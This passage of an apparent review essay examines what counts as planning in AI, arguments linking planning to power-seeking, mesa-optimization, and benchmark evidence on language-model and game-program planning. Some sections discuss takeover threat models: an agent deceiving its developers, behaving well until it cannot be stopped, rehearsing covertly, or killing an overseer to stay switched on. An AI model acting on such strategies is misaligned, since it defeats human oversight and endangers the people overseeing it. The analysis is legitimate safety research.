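Carlsmith then defined the two kinds of planning. An agent plans loosely if it runs something like simulations and its output depends on them in the right way. "In the right way" excludes accidents, such as a simulation that changes the output by overheating the chip. Garfinkel's narrower idea, strict planning, also requires that more thinking time can improve the decision without further training. AlphaGo with search plans in both senses. A network that simulated a few moves within its fixed stack of layers would plan only loosely.

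Carlsmith described the narrower idea differently, requiring the simulations to make a lasting improvement to the agent's overall policy. His test is to give the agent the same input twice and ask whether the simulations it ran the first time could improve its second answer. Garfinkel's review invited this reading by referring to updates to a policy, but a lasting improvement to a policy differs from a better decision after longer thought.

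Suppose a chess program searches for as long as its operator allows, then deletes its search tree after each move. It usually finds a better move in ten minutes than in ten seconds. If the same position comes up the next day, it searches from scratch and plays no better than before. The program plans in the strict sense, but it fails Carlsmith's test.

| Agent | Simulations shape the choice | More thinking time can improve the choice | Earlier simulations improve the next attempt |
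|---|---|---|---|
| Network that looks ahead within one forward pass | Yes | No | No |
| Search program that deletes its tree after each move | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AlphaGo Zero passes Carlsmith's test in training because the training program copies the results of the search into the network's weights. After training, the weights do not change.

Extra thinking time can also help a system that isn't planning. In his review, Garfinkel allowed that planning might emerge in networks with simple recurrence, which feed their own results back in as input. He thought the best evidence would be models that do dramatically better with more time to think. The experimental language model that repeats its computation before answering comes close to providing that evidence, since it needed extra repetitions to work out that the glow sticks were too big. But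 it could have used those repetitions to interpret a sentence, without simulating the consequences of any action.

### Discovering that power is useful

Carlsmith cares most about loose planning, because an agent that models the effects of its actions can notice that power would serve its goal, even if it doesn't improve its policy as it goes along. He imagines developers who have trained several loose planners, none of which sought power. They then train a new one that can run more sophisticated simulations, and on some inputs it finds that seeking power or deceiving its developers works better than behaving as they intended.

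Garfinkel had already argued in his review that an agent can learn what is useful by trial and error. If keeping the queen helps to win at chess, a program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen, with or without planning. In his view, an agent with enough real experience could reach any policy that it could reach by planning.

Carlsmith conceded in the comments that rigid habits learned in training could also favour gaining power. His report contains a possible example, in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team a reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out, and to take the ramps before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith used this to show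 that agents can discover the value of controlling resources, but he said it wasn't clear how much planning they did. The result therefore fits Garfinkel's view at least as well.

A footnote in Carlsmith's report gives a version of the power-seeking argument that doesn't mention planning. Suppose a system reliably brings about some result in a wide range of complex circumstances. If we expect this behaviour to carry over to a new circumstance, and gaining power there would bring about the result, we should expect the system to gain power. Carlsmith likes this version less because it depends heavily on the behaviour carrying over, which is less likely if the system always got its results in training without visibly seeking power. Planning would explain how an agent could recognise an opportunity to gain power that was absent from its training.

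A planning system can recognise an opportunity without taking it, though. Garfinkel imagines developers who penalise a planning system for anything close to violence, and also for using the one door in its training building marked "FIRE EXIT". The system learns a general aversion to violence but a narrow aversion to that door. In a new building, it walks through other fire exits but still avoids violence. Its objectives are faulty, but they don't lead it to seize power. It can predict that killing its overseer would keep it switched on and still rate that plan very badly.

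He makes a similar point about a toy car that doesn't plan. Almost every possible journey requires the car's engine to be on, so in that sense turning it on is a very useful form of power. But if people consistently give the car negative feedback for turning the engine on, it will soon learn to leave it off. Giving the car finer control over its speed allows more possible journeys, but doesn't make it any harder to teach the car to leave the engine off.

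Carlsmith agreed that training might succeed in this way, and called the possibility one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that an aversion to power might be too narrow to hold up as the system became more capable. For example, a system that had learned never to murder people might freeze them instead. Developers also can't train a system to avoid everything that resembles gaining power, because they want it to learn useful things and keep working.

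Garfinkel also pointed to couch potatoes, who plan and understand what power is but mostly stay at home and play video games. Carlsmith answered that a couch potato offered a billion dollars for a few jumping jacks would generally do them. He added that the hard part is building a machine that outperforms people at science, hacking and military strategy but is as harmless as a couch potato. Planning helps explain how a machine could work out that power is useful, but whether it seeks power depends on how it rates the futures it simulates, and developers can at least try to influence those ratings.

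### Acting in ways that training never showed

Garfinkel found another worry more persuasive, which is that planning could let an agent practice out of sight. An agent that learns only by trial and error has to make its early, clumsy attempts in the open. He compared it to a Bond villain who can't plan and has to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bike. Someone would almost certainly notice and stop him. An agent that can rehearse in a simulation its developers can't read may go from cleaning houses to competently trying to take over the world without anyone seeing the steps in between.

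Carlsmith agreed that planning in his lasting sense makes an agent more dangerous, because an agent that changes its own policy without new data is more likely to surprise people. But he thought an agent that plans only in the looser sense could surprise them too. It can learn how to plan through ordinary trial and error, and then plan something that training never rewarded. In the case he worries about most, the agent works out that it should behave well until nobody can stop it, so its behaviour in training looks the way the developers hoped.

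Learned habits can also produce behaviour that nobody expected. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Ackley and Littman evolved simulated creatures in a world where they could hide from predators in trees. The creatures became so attached to trees that they starved rather than leave them. Evolution could not correct this because it happened after the creatures were past reproductive age.

An agent can starve under a tree by blundering, but taking over the world would require a long series of correct decisions. Garfinkel points out that only a tiny share of possible policies would succeed at it, so a random error in what an agent has learned is very unlikely to produce such a policy. This strengthens the case for treating planning as a separate danger, because a planner that carries a faulty objective into a new situation can still work out effective actions there.

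Some planners are also easier to supervise than a learned network. When programmers write the search themselves, they can log every line of play it explores and change how it scores each one. Garfinkel's worry applies mainly to simulations that developers can't interpret, especially planning that has emerged during training without their knowledge.

### Turning up the thinking time

A strict planner can also become more capable without any new training. Garfinkel mentioned that the operator of AlphaGo with search can give it more time by changing one simple parameter. Carlsmith connected this to a worry of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that someone could turn up a machine's intelligence by letting its loops run longer.

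AlphaGo Zero's operator can raise the number of simulations from 1,600 to 160,000 without changing the program's weights, so a safety test at the lower setting wouldn't show what the program can do at the higher one. An agent that could also get more computers, as Clippy does in Branwen's story, could raise the number itself.

Carlsmith accepted that having such a dial would be quite a bit more worrying than having none, but he thought it had little to do with the difference between his idea of planning and Garfinkel's. An agent that plans in the loose sense might have a search depth that anyone can set with one number. An agent whose planning improves its policy might have the relevant settings buried in its network, where neither it nor its operator could reach them. This is a good reply if the narrower idea of planning means lasting improvement. If it means that more thinking time produces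 better decisions, the dial is part of the definition, and the remaining question is who can turn it and how far.

Giving a planner more time to search may not make it much more capable. If Branwen is right that the first few positions bring much of the benefit, each further increase in search will help less. Search in the real world also depends on a model that is never as exact as the rules of Go, and searching for longer won't correct the model's errors. Developers can make learned networks more capable too, by enlarging them or training them for longer. But that produces new weights, which the developers can test before release, whereas a user can give a strict planner more time after testing is over.

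### Whether developers could do without planners

If planning adds danger, developers might try to build capable systems that don't plan. Garfinkel thinks this is possible in principle, since a learner with enough experience can match a planner, but that it is often hopelessly inefficient. Carlsmith doubts that it would work for some tasks. His example in the Open Philanthropy document is having to build a working car on a new planet, from unfamiliar materials and by a deadline. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without predicting what different designs would do.

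His report is more cautious. It says people have often wrongly argued that AI would need some ability because humans use it for the same task. It also warns that a collection of systems can plan even if none of its parts does. A company might combine one system that proposes business strategies with others that forecast earnings, check whether a strategy is legal and assign the work. Together they would do a chief executive's planning.

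Developers might also create a planner unintentionally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

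Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights for ones that give a low loss. If it finds a network that is itself an optimizer, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls that network a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The network's objective may differ from the training objective. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

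This definition matches neither strict nor loose planning. A network that searched through plans within one forward pass could be a mesa-optimizer without being a strict planner, and Carlsmith's loose planners don't need the explicitly represented objective that a mesa-optimizer has. A mesa-optimizer also gets both its search and its objective from training, whereas programmers wrote AlphaGo Zero's search and specified what counts as winning.

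Hubinger and colleagues offer two reasons why training might favour such a network. One concerns variety. Suppose an agent will meet N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend in total. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest over all N situations. The work that goes into each situation is then

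(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and building a network that can do 10 bits of its own searching uses 200 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, while one with search gets 800/10 + 10 = 90. With 100 kinds, the totals are 10 without search and 8 + 10 = 18 with it. Search gives more bits per situation when there are many kinds, because the network can apply all its own search to the situation it is actually in.

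The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that every situation needs a completely different policy. In Go, what an agent learns from one position often improves its play in thousands of others, so it doesn't need as much separate training for each position as the model assumes.

The other reason is compression, since a general method for finding paths takes less space to store than a list of every turn in a long maze, and it works in any maze. If training is biased toward simple solutions, it may produce the general method even when the agent is trained on only one maze.

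Hubinger and colleagues also describe pressures that favour ready-made rules of thumb over internal search. One is that developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, and another is any penalty on running time. They said that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers. They also assumed that internal search leads to coherent objectives, but admitted in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

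### Why training might not favour inner search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), an online forum post, disputes the argument from compression. It argues that search programs are short, but short programs can be very slow. The shortest way to sort a list, for example, may be to shuffle it repeatedly until it happens to be in order. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, whereas gradient descent has to work within fixed limits on computation and memory. The post uses the example of a hypothetical network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within those limits. Any computation used to compare candidate plans is then unavailable for a better rule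 of thumb, so training may produce a diffuse bundle of such rules.

The post acknowledges that training might still produce search for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes. It might also produce systems that pursue goals without searching, as a thermostat steers towards a temperature without comparing alternatives. The post offers the intuition that, at the same level of capability, search may be more likely than this kind of control to go catastrophically wrong in new situations. If the intuition is right, a network that nobody can read might be safer than a short, readable program that searches for whatever best meets a simple objective.

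John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, objected in the comments that the post defined search too narrowly. He counts as search any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Comparing every option is the crudest such method, and people mostly solve hard problems by breaking them into parts and using analogies. The post's author replied that people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly, which is not very search-like. De Groot's chess master, who examined 44 positions before moving, roughly fits this description. Wentworth would still say the master was searching, so the two disagree partly about what the word means. But the argument about the computing budget is strongest against crude search and much weaker against a method that needs only a few well-chosen candidates.

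The author gave AlphaStar as an example of a system that plays a very complex strategy game, very likely without comparing many possibilities before it acts. AlphaZero's network without its search was a harder case. The author expected that it doesn't search either, but noted that it learned by imitating a search and so might make similar mistakes in new situations. A network trained to copy a planner that seeks power could likewise learn to seek power without planning itself.

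The case against inner search also depends on the fixed amount of computation in a single pass. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that search would be easier for a network to learn if it could store intermediate results and return to them, because it would have more time to finish its calculations. A language model that writes out its reasoning has this kind of memory, so it could compare several plans in turn even if a single pass is too short to compare any.

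## The view that learned networks cannot plan well enough

If learned networks couldn't plan well, there would be little reason to worry about what they might plan. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models can't plan well because of how they produce an answer. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped invent the networks behind modern computer vision, reaches the same conclusion based on what the models learn.

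A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It adds the token to the text and runs again to predict the one after that.

### Retrieval in place of search

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that a language model "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own" because its forward pass has a fixed length. Their example is asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in formal logic. No procedure can settle every such question, yet a model that answers "yes" or "no" spends no longer on it than on any other question. They think the model is doing approximate retrieval, which means recalling and blending pieces of its training text.

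Retrieval can produce plans that look sensible. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish knowing what a plan usually contains from assembling steps that work together. A model can list what a wedding needs, but people discover that one step prevents another only when they carry out the list. When the researchers changed the rules of their test problems so that actions no longer interfered, the models guessed workable plans more often.

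The same group also tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could correct its own answers when asked to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was bad at this task and no better at checking solutions. Criticising its own answers made its results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. This is a serious problem for search, because generating more options helps only if the agent can tell which are good. AlphaGo Zero uses its value network and the rules of Go to do that.

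### LeCun's missing world model

LeCun thinks an agent needs a model that predicts the state of the world after an action. "You can use that for planning," he said in a talk that Brown University (2026) reported. In the same talk he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has a commercial interest in the alternative. According to Fortune (2025), his company, AMI Labs, aims to build systems that understand physics and plan complex actions.

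In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these remarks in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The previous month, in Paris, he had cited the limits of language models in dismissing warnings that developers could lose control of them, as Alliancy reported in *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*.

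He also argues that text contains too little information. In an interview that IT之家 summarised in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he estimated that a large model trains on about 100 terabytes of text, and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through the eyes, at roughly 2 megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. But much of what a child sees in one second repeats what was there the second before, so we can't tell from the byte totals which source teaches more about planning.

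*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) gives a more careful version of LeCun's objection. It accepts that language models contain some structure resembling a world model, but argues that their training does not force this structure to be causally consistent or to update correctly after each action. The structure may therefore work in familiar domains and fail elsewhere.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) replies to LeCun's 2022 argument that language models can't plan because they predict tokens rather than states of the world. The paper says this argument confuses a network's output with what the network represents internally. Networks that learned to predict moves in Othello and chess turned out to represent the board, though they output only moves. This shows that predicting sequences can produce a model of a small, exact world, but it is much weaker evidence that the same is true of kitchens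 or roads.

LeCun's exception for programming matters for the debate about danger because hacking, which is on Carlsmith's list of routes to power, consists largely of reading and writing code. A model that couldn't drive a car might still be good at hacking.

### A Blocksworld problem with and without its usual names

Kambhampati's claim is easier to test than LeCun's, because planning researchers have long used problems with exact rules. In one of these, Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can pick up a block from the table, unstack one from another, put one down, or stack one on another. It holds one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it.

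*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a problem with four blocks, named here by colour. At the start, red is on blue, blue is on green, and yellow is alone on the table. The goal is to have yellow on green and red on blue.

Red is already on blue, which is half of the goal, but the plan has to undo this and restore it later. Yellow can't go on green until blue has moved, and the hand can't take blue while red is on top of it. The plan takes eight steps. The hand has to unstack red, put it down, unstack blue and put it down. It can then pick up yellow and stack it on green, and pick up red and stack it back on blue.

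Text about stacking blocks is common, so a model might solve a block-stacking problem by recall. Kambhampati's group tested this with a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A statement that the red block is on the blue block becomes "object a craves object b". The rules connecting these words are the same, so a conventional planning program can solve both versions equally easily. A model that relies on text about blocks in its training data should do much worse on the disguised one.

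The strange vocabulary could also confuse a model that does reason. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* by giving GPT-4 a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems.

### PlanBench scores up to o1

Both versions belong to PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Kambhampati's group introduced in 2022. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the first models the group tested, GPT-3 and BLOOM, did badly on problems that had at most five blocks and mostly needed eight steps or fewer.

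By September 2024, the best ordinary language model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of PlanBench's 600 plain Blocksworld problems, but no ordinary model had reached 5% on the disguised version. Those results fitted the retrieval explanation well.

OpenAI then released o1-preview, a "reasoning model" trained to write a long series of intermediate tokens before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When they replaced the names with random strings, in case the original disguise had appeared in its training data, it still solved 37.3% of the problems, while earlier models had solved none.

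In the same evaluation, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 undisguised problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems made impossible by a contradictory goal, the model correctly identified 27 as impossible and produced a full plan that couldn't work for 54.

Valmeekam and colleagues still described ordinary language models as approximate retrievers, but they called o1 an approximate reasoner, a substantial change to the sceptical position. The model's written reasoning is the obvious explanation for the jump in scores, though OpenAI kept the details of its design secret.

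### Whether a written chain is a tree search

The constant-time argument applies to each token, but a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes these tokens as carrying a computation's state from one forward pass to the next. As in the proofs about chain of thought, the model can therefore take more steps on a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues objected in 2024 that asking for step-by-step working changes the original question. That may be fair about a single forward pass, but people use the whole system, including the tokens it writes before answering.

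In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues explain how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. The model writes intermediate tokens and an answer to a problem, a separate program checks the answer, and training makes sequences that ended in correct answers more likely. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as moving the test half of "generate and test" into the model. This training resembles the way AlphaGo Zero learns from the results of finished games.

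A written chain of reasoning can contain everything tree search requires. The model can propose a series of actions, work out where they lead, reject them and return to an earlier point to try something else. Kambhampati and colleagues print part of R1's output on a disguised Blocksworld problem, in which it proposes a plan, goes through the conditions for each step, and goes back to check whether an earlier step has removed one of them.

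In AlphaGo Zero, the programmers' code keeps the records of the search, while a language model writing a chain of thought has only its text and whatever its network has learned about using it. The model can lose track of a block, try the same dead end twice, or never return to a promising option. If the chain really simulates actions, and a longer chain leads to better plans, the model is a strict planner in the sense that Carlsmith and Garfinkel discussed, and its search is one that the network has learned to carry out.

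The wording of a chain of thought is weak evidence that a model is reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that training checks only the answer, so a model can be rewarded for a chain whose steps make no sense. When R1 writes "aha", we can be certain only that the next forward pass has one more token as input. *State over Tokens* also warns against taking the English meaning of the tokens as an explanation of the computation. Better evidence for reasoning is that models can solve some unfamiliar problems only when they generate these tokens.

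Developers have also tried putting a search program around a language model. In a method called Tree of Thoughts, a program prompts the model for several partial solutions and explores them as branches. Kambhampati and colleagues objected that the tree is a way of generating varied prompts, which people have to design for each kind of problem, and that any guarantee of correctness comes from an outside check.

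DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 lists Monte Carlo tree search among the team's unsuccessful attempts in developing the model. The team divided answers into smaller steps and used a value network to guide a search through them, hoping to train the model on the results, as was done with AlphaGo Zero. But a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game. The team limited how far the search could expand each point, which risked leaving it stuck on mediocre answers, and found it hard to train a value network that could judge partial answers well. DeepSeek instead got its strong results by rewarding correct answers, without a programmed tree search.

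### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over them

The best-known case against reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need at least 255.

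"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models such as R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that didn't write out long reasoning. On small puzzles, the versions without it did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models also started to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the Tower of Hanoi algorithm hardly helped.

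In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple team had included unsolvable cases, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

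Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured models' willingness to type out a very long list. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote it with high accuracy. He called these tests preliminary because he had run too few of them for firm statistics.

Lawsen's point about length doesn't explain all the failures. By his estimate of 10 tokens per move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks, but most models failed before 9. Lawsen suggested that they chose to stop early. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes well before the end of the list, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks. They removed the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks, but pointed out that models already failed at river crossings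 with three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

The river-crossing result is stronger evidence that the models plan poorly, since it involves a short plan with awkward constraints. The Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can follow a known procedure without error. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has only about an 8% chance of completing 255 moves without a mistake. Lawsen's alternative test isn't much better as a measure of planning, because programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are common and a model could have memorised one.

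### Newer models against planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder and cleaner test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and their results now include a model from 2026. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, parcel delivery, lifts and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks.

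Each language model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a separate program checked the plan. The conventional planners, which search explicitly, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
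| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The classical planners Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, but language models can now solve serious planning problems too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, solved only 14 fewer problems when the names in them were disguised. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer, which suggests that the names still helped it considerably.

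Gemini may have recognised some of the disguised problems. In its written reasoning, it often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure, but never the remaining four. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its performance depended mainly on recalling familiar puzzles, the total should have fallen more in the domains it did not recognise.

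The models' success may still depend partly on general recipes. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks, which avoids the difficult choice of which blocks to leave in place. It did best in domains where the actions repeat. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Scorpion Maidu solved more problems in Sokoban (22 to 15) and in a domain about coordinating planetary rovers (31 to 16). But choosing a suitable recipe and applying it correctly for hundreds of steps is a useful kind of planning competence, even when it involves little search.

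Newer models also handle long plans better than o1-preview did. Several produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729. These results rule out a general collapse after a few dozen moves, but they don't show how the newer models would do at river crossings, because the tests did not use the Apple puzzles.

### Costs, guarantees and questions about every plan

Conventional planners still use far less computation than language models. They run on a single processor core and typically solve problems in seconds, while R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy. Gemini would compare less favourably if the planners could use a similar amount of computation.

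Language models also guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues could discard invalid plans because they had a program to check them, but a company using a model to run a warehouse might not have one. Their test also accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and conventional planners are still clearly better at it.

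In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change. Neither size nor written reasoning helped much with judging whether a situation could ever arise, or what must happen at some point in every successful plan. Those questions require considering all the possible routes, rather than finding one plan that works.

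Huang and colleagues also gave the models files in which to record visited states, dead ends and unexplored options, the same records a search program keeps. Seven of the eight models tested this way did no better than with ordinary written reasoning. Having somewhere to store a search tree wasn't enough to make these smaller models search well, though much larger models might use the files better.

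In Kambhampati's own remedy, "LLM-Modulo", a language model proposes plans, and separate programs check them and return criticisms until one passes. The combined system is sound if the checkers are, and Valmeekam and colleagues report that an earlier version solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems with an ordinary language model. This makes the sceptical view less reassuring, because anyone who can write a checker, or let a model test its plans in a simulator, can build a system that plans better than the network alone.

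## How well game programs play with and without search

If only competence matters, a learned function that gets the same results as a program that searches is just as dangerous. Games are a good way to test whether a learned function can match those results, because researchers can run the same program with and without search and compare the two versions' Elo ratings.

### AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off

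In 2017, Silver and colleagues tested the larger version of AlphaGo Zero with and without search, after it had trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. In a tournament of Go programs, it earned a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds before every move and 3,055 when it used the network alone.

That is a gap of 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network's expected score against the full program is

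1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) ≈ 0.0000047

or about one win in 211,000 games. Nobody has played enough games to check this. The figure depends on the results of other programs with ratings in between, and on the assumption that advantages add up along the chain. The formula does work well over shorter distances. AlphaGo Zero finished 327 points above AlphaGo Master, a similar program that had started by learning from human games, which gives an expected score of 0.87. In a separate match with much longer thinking times, it won 89 games out of 100.

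The network alone was still a strong player by human standards. Its Elo rating was 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which implies an expected win rate of about 37% against it. The expected win rate was about 2% against the version that beat Lee Sedol the following year.

DeepMind had trained the network to predict the search's choices, but the network still fell far short of the search. One reason is that the searches it learned from took about 0.4 seconds each, while the full program had five seconds per move in the tournament, more than ten times as long. The published ratings don't show how much of the gap comes from this difference in time and how much from the network's failure to copy even the shorter searches.

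### A chess network trained on Stockfish's ratings

DeepMind designed AlphaGo Zero's network for use in a search that runs it many times per move, so it had to be fast. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network not designed for search could play chess.

The dataset came from 10 million games that people played on Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion move values, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days, or 24 years, to calculate.

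Stockfish expresses its ratings in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted them with a standard formula:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn, or 100 centipawns, gives a win percentage of about 59%. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained transformers to predict each move's bin. Their largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected win percentage.

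They also tested the network on 10,000 chess puzzles. In each puzzle, the player has to find a particular series of moves from a given position, and a program gets credit only if it finds every move. The largest network solved 95.4%, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. It can't have looked up most of the answers, as Block's conversation machine would, so it must have learned something about chess that carries over to new positions.

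### Ratings against people, bots and other programs

The researchers then let the network play blitz games on Lichess, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. It earned a rating of 2895, grandmaster level on that site, over 174 games against people, but only 2299 over 228 games played mostly against bots.

Part of this difference may come from the ratings. People on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. People also tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on and sometimes escape. But Ruoss and colleagues recruited strong chess players to study the games, and they found a single tactical blunder explained most of the losses to bots. A player who blunders on only 1% of moves has about a one-in-three chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves. A program that searches will usually exploit the blunder,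 while a human playing quickly may miss it.

The researchers also held a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that volunteers maintain. The researchers ran both programs with a search of 400 simulations, with the policy network alone, and with the value network alone. In the value-only version, the program tries each legal move and picks the one that leads to the position with the best rating.

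| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None beyond rating each move | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | None beyond rating each move | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None beyond rating each move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | None beyond rating each move | 1992 | 82.0% |
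| AlphaZero, full | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | None beyond rating each move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used to label the data | 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, normal play | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

Only the differences between programs' ratings are meaningful on an Elo scale, so the researchers set this one by giving their largest network a rating of 2299, which it had earned against bots.

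The largest transformer finished 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data, which gives it an expected score of about 0.09 against that version. AlphaZero's rating fell by 478 points when it used only its value network instead of the full search, and by 693 when it used only its policy network. For Leela, the drops were 440 and 566 points. Puzzle scores understate the gap between playing with and without search. The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as the full AlphaZero, but its expected score in games against AlphaZero is only about 0.27. A puzzle takes only a few moves, so a player has many more chances to go wrong in a game.

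Ruoss and colleagues warn that direct comparisons between the programs come "with a lot of caveats". AlphaZero and Leela receive the earlier moves of a game as input, while the transformers receive little more than the current position. AlphaZero and Leela also learned by playing themselves rather than from Stockfish's ratings. The transformer's large lead over AlphaZero's policy network therefore doesn't show that learning from Stockfish works better than self-play. Comparing one program with and without search, or networks of different sizes trained the same way, is safer.

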